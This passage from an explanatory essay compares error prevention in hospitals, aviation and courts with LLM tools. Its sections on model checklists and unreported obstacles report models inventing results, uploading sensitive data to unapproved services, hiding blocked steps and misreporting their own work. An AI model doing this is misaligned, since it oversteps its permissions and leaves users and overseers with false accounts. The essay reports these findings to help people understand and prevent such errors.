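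Anthropic also took weeks to find the causes, although it had full access. Its usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. The company's remedies included fixing the routing, reversing the faulty changes and running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

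Customers can watch for such faults by running their fixed set of test items every day, not only after an update. If the error rate rises when nothing has changed on their side, the cause is probably on the developer's side. This works only for large faults. Of 100 daily test items, the first fault would have affected an average of 16 in its worst hour but fewer than one in its early weeks.

### Who can remove which cause

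Finding a cause is of practical use only to somebody who can change it. With LLM tools, the means of doing so are divided among three parties:

| Party | What it can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the documents supplied, whether to rely on the answer | Standing instructions, search software, the model |
| Deploying organisation | Standing instructions, source documents, permissions, automatic checks, the choice of model | The model's training, the developer's servers |
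| Developer | Training, server software, tests before and after release | The customer's documents, permissions and checks |

Peerally and colleagues call a similar difficulty in hospitals the "problem of many hands". When a drug company or equipment supplier has contributed to an accident, the hospital tends to take full responsibility, although it cannot make that company change. A company can make the same mistake with a language model by writing ever longer instructions to correct a fault in the developer's servers. It would do better to send the developer the saved input, the time of the request and the error rate over repeated runs.

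The opposite mistake is to blame the model and wait for a better one. The deepest cause of an invented court case probably lies in training, for the statistical reasons given earlier, and no law firm can change that. But a firm can set its filing software to reject any citation it can't match in a legal database. This is a strong action, as hospitals use the term, and like Card's wristband check, it works without removing the deeper cause.

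Individual users have the fewest corrective actions available, and most of these, such as reading more carefully, would count as weak. But users are often the first to notice an error, so the other two parties depend on their reports. People report errors more readily when they don't expect blame.

Whoever makes the change should then rerun the saved case to check that the error is gone, and run a set of ordinary cases to check for new ones. Telling the tool to read every date in the British order would correct the invoice in the example, but the tool would then misread dates from American suppliers.

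## Checklists, feedback and accountability: practices that work by changing people

Organisations try to prevent errors by changing the system around the work, for example by correcting an instruction or a permission, and also by changing how people behave. A checklist makes up for poor memory, training builds skill, rest restores attention, and the prospect of a penalty gives people a reason to take care. A language model does not get tired or afraid, so some of these practices have no effect on it and others work differently.

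### What a surgical checklist does

A checklist names steps that people know how to do but sometimes leave out. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are reminders, such as checking whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others change how the team works together. For example, everyone gives their name and role, which should make it easier for a junior nurse to speak up later.

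*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients in eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced a checklist. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. *Surgical checklists* and many other articles repeat these figures. Ontario then told its hospitals to use such checklists, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined the results at 101 hospitals there.

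| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | about 7,700 | about 215,700 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

Deaths in Ontario fell by only 8.5%, which could have been due to chance. The sample was large enough to rule out a big effect, since the confidence interval excluded any reduction in the odds of death of more than about 20%.

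One explanation is that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a ticked form doesn't show that anybody stopped to talk. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, favoured this explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. Another explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during those months would have made the checklist look more effective.

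Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 of them. In one, which covered 6,935 American patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and most other infections did not clearly change. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports 62% lower mortality with a checklist at a Brazilian heart hospital. But teams may skip a checklist when a patient is close to death, which would make the checklist look more effective than it is.

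The best evidence for the checklist is a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which introduced it to departments in random order. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but ordering them to use one may achieve very little.

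### Checklists for models

Written instructions to an LLM tool look much like a checklist and address the same weakness, because models also leave things out. The instructions stay in the model's input, so it can't forget them as a surgeon might, but it can still fail to follow them.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that used every word on a list. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. Models also tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones. Few offices would give 500 instructions at once, and newer models are probably better at this. OpenAI concedes in *GPT-6 Astra* that earlier models could lose the original request or its constraints as a task developed, and claims that GPT-6 Astra does so less.

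A model can also follow every instruction and still do something that no professional would. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from its own employees' work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, examples included inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI blamed the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat anything the user had not forbidden as allowed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models, believes that the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. A surgical checklist can be short because surgeons' years of training cover everything else, but a checklist for a model may need to include prohibitions that a surgeon would find obvious.

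Checklists work better on models when they are phrased as questions. In 3,000 trials for Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code prone to ten common failures and then reviewed it. They caught the critical failure 13% of the time when simply asked to review their code, and every time when asked what could break in use. In one example, the code made every customer's computer wait the same time before retrying a failed request, so they would all retry at once and overload the server. The models approved this code, but they explained the problem correctly when asked what would happen if 1,000 customers used it simultaneously.

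That question contains much of the answer, because whoever wrote it already knew about the failure. Checklist items for people are also based on known problems, so they help only with those problems. A fair test would also ask the models these questions about correct code, in case they report a fault whenever someone suggests one.

An organisation can therefore turn each checklist item into a separate request and require evidence with the answer, such as the sentence in the contract that sets the notice period. Ordinary software can block the document's release until every item has an answer. This is stricter than any check in the Ontario hospitals, though it doesn't establish whether the answers are true.

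### Learning from errors

People also learn from their errors, but telling them about an error doesn't always help. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 comparisons and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of them. They thought feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and does harm when it directs attention to the person.

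Error-management training goes further and encourages people to make errors while they learn. In a typical course on new software, trainees get little guidance and explore on their own. The instructor tells them that errors are a natural part of learning, while a comparison group follows correct steps from a manual. Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 such studies:

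| When researchers measured performance | Advantage of error-management training, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| During training | −0.15 |
| After training | 0.56 |
| After training, on tasks like those practised | 0.20 |
| After training, on tasks that needed a new solution | 0.80 |

Trainees who make errors look slightly worse during the course but do better afterwards, especially on unfamiliar problems. Earlier work by the same researchers suggests this is because the trainees learn to control their frustration and get into the habit of asking themselves what went wrong and what to try next.

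Something similar happens when developers train a model on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make the successful ones more likely. But this training normally ends before the customer gets the model. A user's correction doesn't change the parameters, so it lasts only if a person or program saves it.

| Where the correction goes | Whom it affects | What can go wrong |
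|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The user, until the conversation ends | The next session starts without it |
| A memory feature | The user, in later sessions | The software may not retrieve it, or may apply it to the wrong case |
| The standing instructions | Everyone who uses the tool | It competes with all the other instructions |
| A source document | Everyone whose question leads to that document | The search may return an older copy |
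| The developer's training data | Everyone who uses a later model | It may take months, and the developer may not use it |

Memory features have made corrections last longer without changing how models learn. They save notes from earlier conversations and add some of them to the input of later ones, which is closer to leaving a note for a temporary worker than to training an employee. A note that gives the rule, such as "our British suppliers write the day first", is more useful than one that corrects a single invoice, such as "the date is 3 April". Notes in a personal memory don't reach colleagues, so each of them may have to correct the same error.

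Models are easier to correct than people in one respect. A firm with 20 clerks has to teach a new rule to each of them, and some will forget it. A line added to a model's standing instructions reaches every session at once, but any error in that line does too.

### Tired people and long inputs

Employers limit the length of shifts because tired people make more errors. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports an American trial of two schedules for first-year doctors in intensive care. There were 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, which had shifts of 24 hours or more, and 100 on a schedule with shorter shifts.

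Rest helps, but shorter shifts can also increase errors if they leave each doctor with more patients. A later trial in six children's intensive care units, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), found 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days with shorter shifts, against 79 with longer ones. Doctors on the shorter shifts had more patients each (8.8 against 6.7), and the difference in error rates disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this.

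Attention also fades long before the end of a shift. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Checking page after page of mostly correct LLM output is a similar task, so rest and rotation still matter when a tool does the writing and people check it.

The tool doesn't get tired, but its accuracy can fall as its input grows. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, gave 18 models simple tasks and changed only the length of the input. The models became less reliable as the input got longer. Errors already in a long record can lower accuracy further, as they did in Sinha's running totals.

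Newer models can work for days, with mixed results. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a weekend experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tried to build a new version of the programming language Python. The model could manage its own context, keep notes in a folder and delegate work to other agents. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had written a lot of code. Ronacher, a software engineer, calls the model "absolutely impressive" but found nothing of value in that code. This was one ambitious project without a comparison, and a shorter run might have failed too.

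Measurements of performance on long tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates the length of coding task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if breaking the rules counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider either figure robust. Longer tasks also tend to be harder and have more steps, so a lower success rate on them isn't by itself evidence of anything like fatigue.

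Starting a new session with a short summary immediately removes the clutter of a long input, whereas a tired person needs sleep. The summary may omit an important constraint, however, just as a doctor may leave something out when handing over to another doctor. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, found 23% fewer medical errors in nine hospitals after doctors adopted a standard handover format and trained in using it. A fixed format should help a model too, because it makes missing items easier to see.

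### Getting people to report errors

An organisation can learn only from errors it hears about, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. American aviation deals with this through a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or licence suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

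Those exclusions separate a "just culture" from a wholly blame-free one. In a widely used version by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, the response depends on the person's choices, not on how much harm followed. Managers console someone who made an ordinary slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky shortcut, and punish someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. A nurse who misreads a label therefore gets the same treatment whether the patient dies or is unharmed.

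Better reporting can make an organisation look worse. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found that, among nursing teams in two hospitals, better-led teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors. Their nurses were probably more willing to talk about errors. If managers reward a fall in reported errors, they may get fewer reports without any fall in actual errors.

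### Obstacles a model leaves out

The counterpart in an LLM tool is a final message listing what the tool failed to do. Suppose someone asks an agent to reconcile 12 monthly accounts and the file for June is missing. The agent should report the missing file. If it only presents an annual total, with June estimated or left out, the reader may assume that the work is complete.

Newer models are not always more honest about their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to passages of the card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most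 other alignment tests, which look for conduct the developer or user would not want. Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Instructions can therefore have some of the same effect on a model as a just culture has on a nurse. But the nurse stays silent out of fear, while a plausible cause of the model's omissions is training that rewards work for looking finished. If the grader can't see that June was missing, a report that mentions the gap may score lower than one that doesn't, much as "I don't know" scores lower than a lucky guess.

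Another OpenAI project resembles the pilots' immunity more closely. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. The training rewarded this report only for honesty, and nothing in the report could lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The report can't disclose errors the model hasn't detected, which probably include many fabrications.

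Users of other tools can ask for a final list that marks each requested step as done, not done or blocked. Software should check the list against the record of the tool's actions where it can, because the model also writes the list and may get it wrong. An organisation can also test a tool by removing a file the task needs, running the task 60 times and counting how often the report mentions the missing file.

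### Why a penalty can't deter a model

Accountability changes people's behaviour in at least two ways. Penalties deter, and research on crime suggests that the likelihood of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Many professionals also feel a duty to clients, patients or the court, and would check their work even if nobody could punish them.

Accountability can make people check machines more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified the aid more often and made fewer errors from trusting it. Students accountable for other things, such as fast responses, did not show this improvement. Managers should not expect reviewers to find more errors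 if they are held accountable for the number of documents they clear.

None of this works on a model, because it has no money or licence to lose and no record of an earlier sanction unless somebody puts one in its input. A prompt that threatens a fine may change the output, but only as any other wording might. The closest thing to a penalty is a low score during training, which changes the model's parameters directly, without relying on fear. But companies respond to lost customers and lawsuits, so a penalty can improve a tool if it falls on the business that makes or deploys it.

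### Courts and the person who signs

American federal courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The same rule applies whether a junior colleague, a search engine or a language model produced the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

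| Case | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 fine |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | February 2025 | $5,000 in fines for three lawyers, one of whom the judge also removed from the case |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | May 2025 | About $31,100 towards the other side's costs |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | July 2025 | Public reprimand and removal from the case for three lawyers |
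| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | September 2025 | $10,000 fine |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* | 2026 | $2,500 sanction |

In *Wadsworth*, one lawyer had used the AI tool and the other two had signed without checking the citations. The judge fined all three. Courts tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit the error promptly. The judge in *Mata* wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the error early instead of defending the invented decisions. This leniency gives lawyers some reason to report their own errors, as the aviation rules do for pilots.

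The number of cases in Charlotin's database has kept rising despite sanctions. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* had already concluded in 2025 that fines and embarrassment were not working, because otherwise there would not be so many cases to cite. This is good evidence that sanctions haven't solved the problem, but they may still have had some effect. Far more lawyers now use AI, so the total might have grown faster without sanctions. To find out, researchers would need to compare the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations before and after a well-publicised sanction, in courts that imposed one and courts that didn't.

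There are reasons to expect a small effect. Suppose it takes two hours to check a brief, which costs the lawyer $600 in billable time, and an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of leading to a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $50, so the fine alone doesn't make checking worthwhile. Public embarrassment and lost clients make the consequences much worse, but they only deter a lawyer who thinks about them. Somebody who believes the tool is reliable doesn't see a risk, and many of the people in the database are litigants without a lawyer, who may never have heard of *Mata*.

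### Is it fair to blame the user?

Critics object that blaming the person at the end of the process protects everyone else who contributed to the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they may absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A firm that dismisses the lawyer who signed the motion, or ends its post-mortem at "user error", may never ask why the tool invents cases or why the lawyer had one evening to finish the motion.

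The objection is weak for invented citations. The lawyer can easily look up each case, has a duty to do so, and is the last person able to stop the error before it reaches the judge. The objection is much stronger when the user had no realistic way to find the error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a false statement about refunds from the airline's website chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the passenger could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay.

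Some courts also look beyond the person who signed. In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London said that heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such errors, and that in future it would ask whether they had done so. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* considered the firm's conduct but decided that it had acted reasonably and did not sanction it.

Whoever sets a reviewer's workload should be responsible for it. A reviewer who has to approve 200 AI drafts in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, even a conscientious reviewer can check at most 48, and the other 152 go out unchecked. Disciplining that reviewer for a missed error would not give the next reviewer more time.
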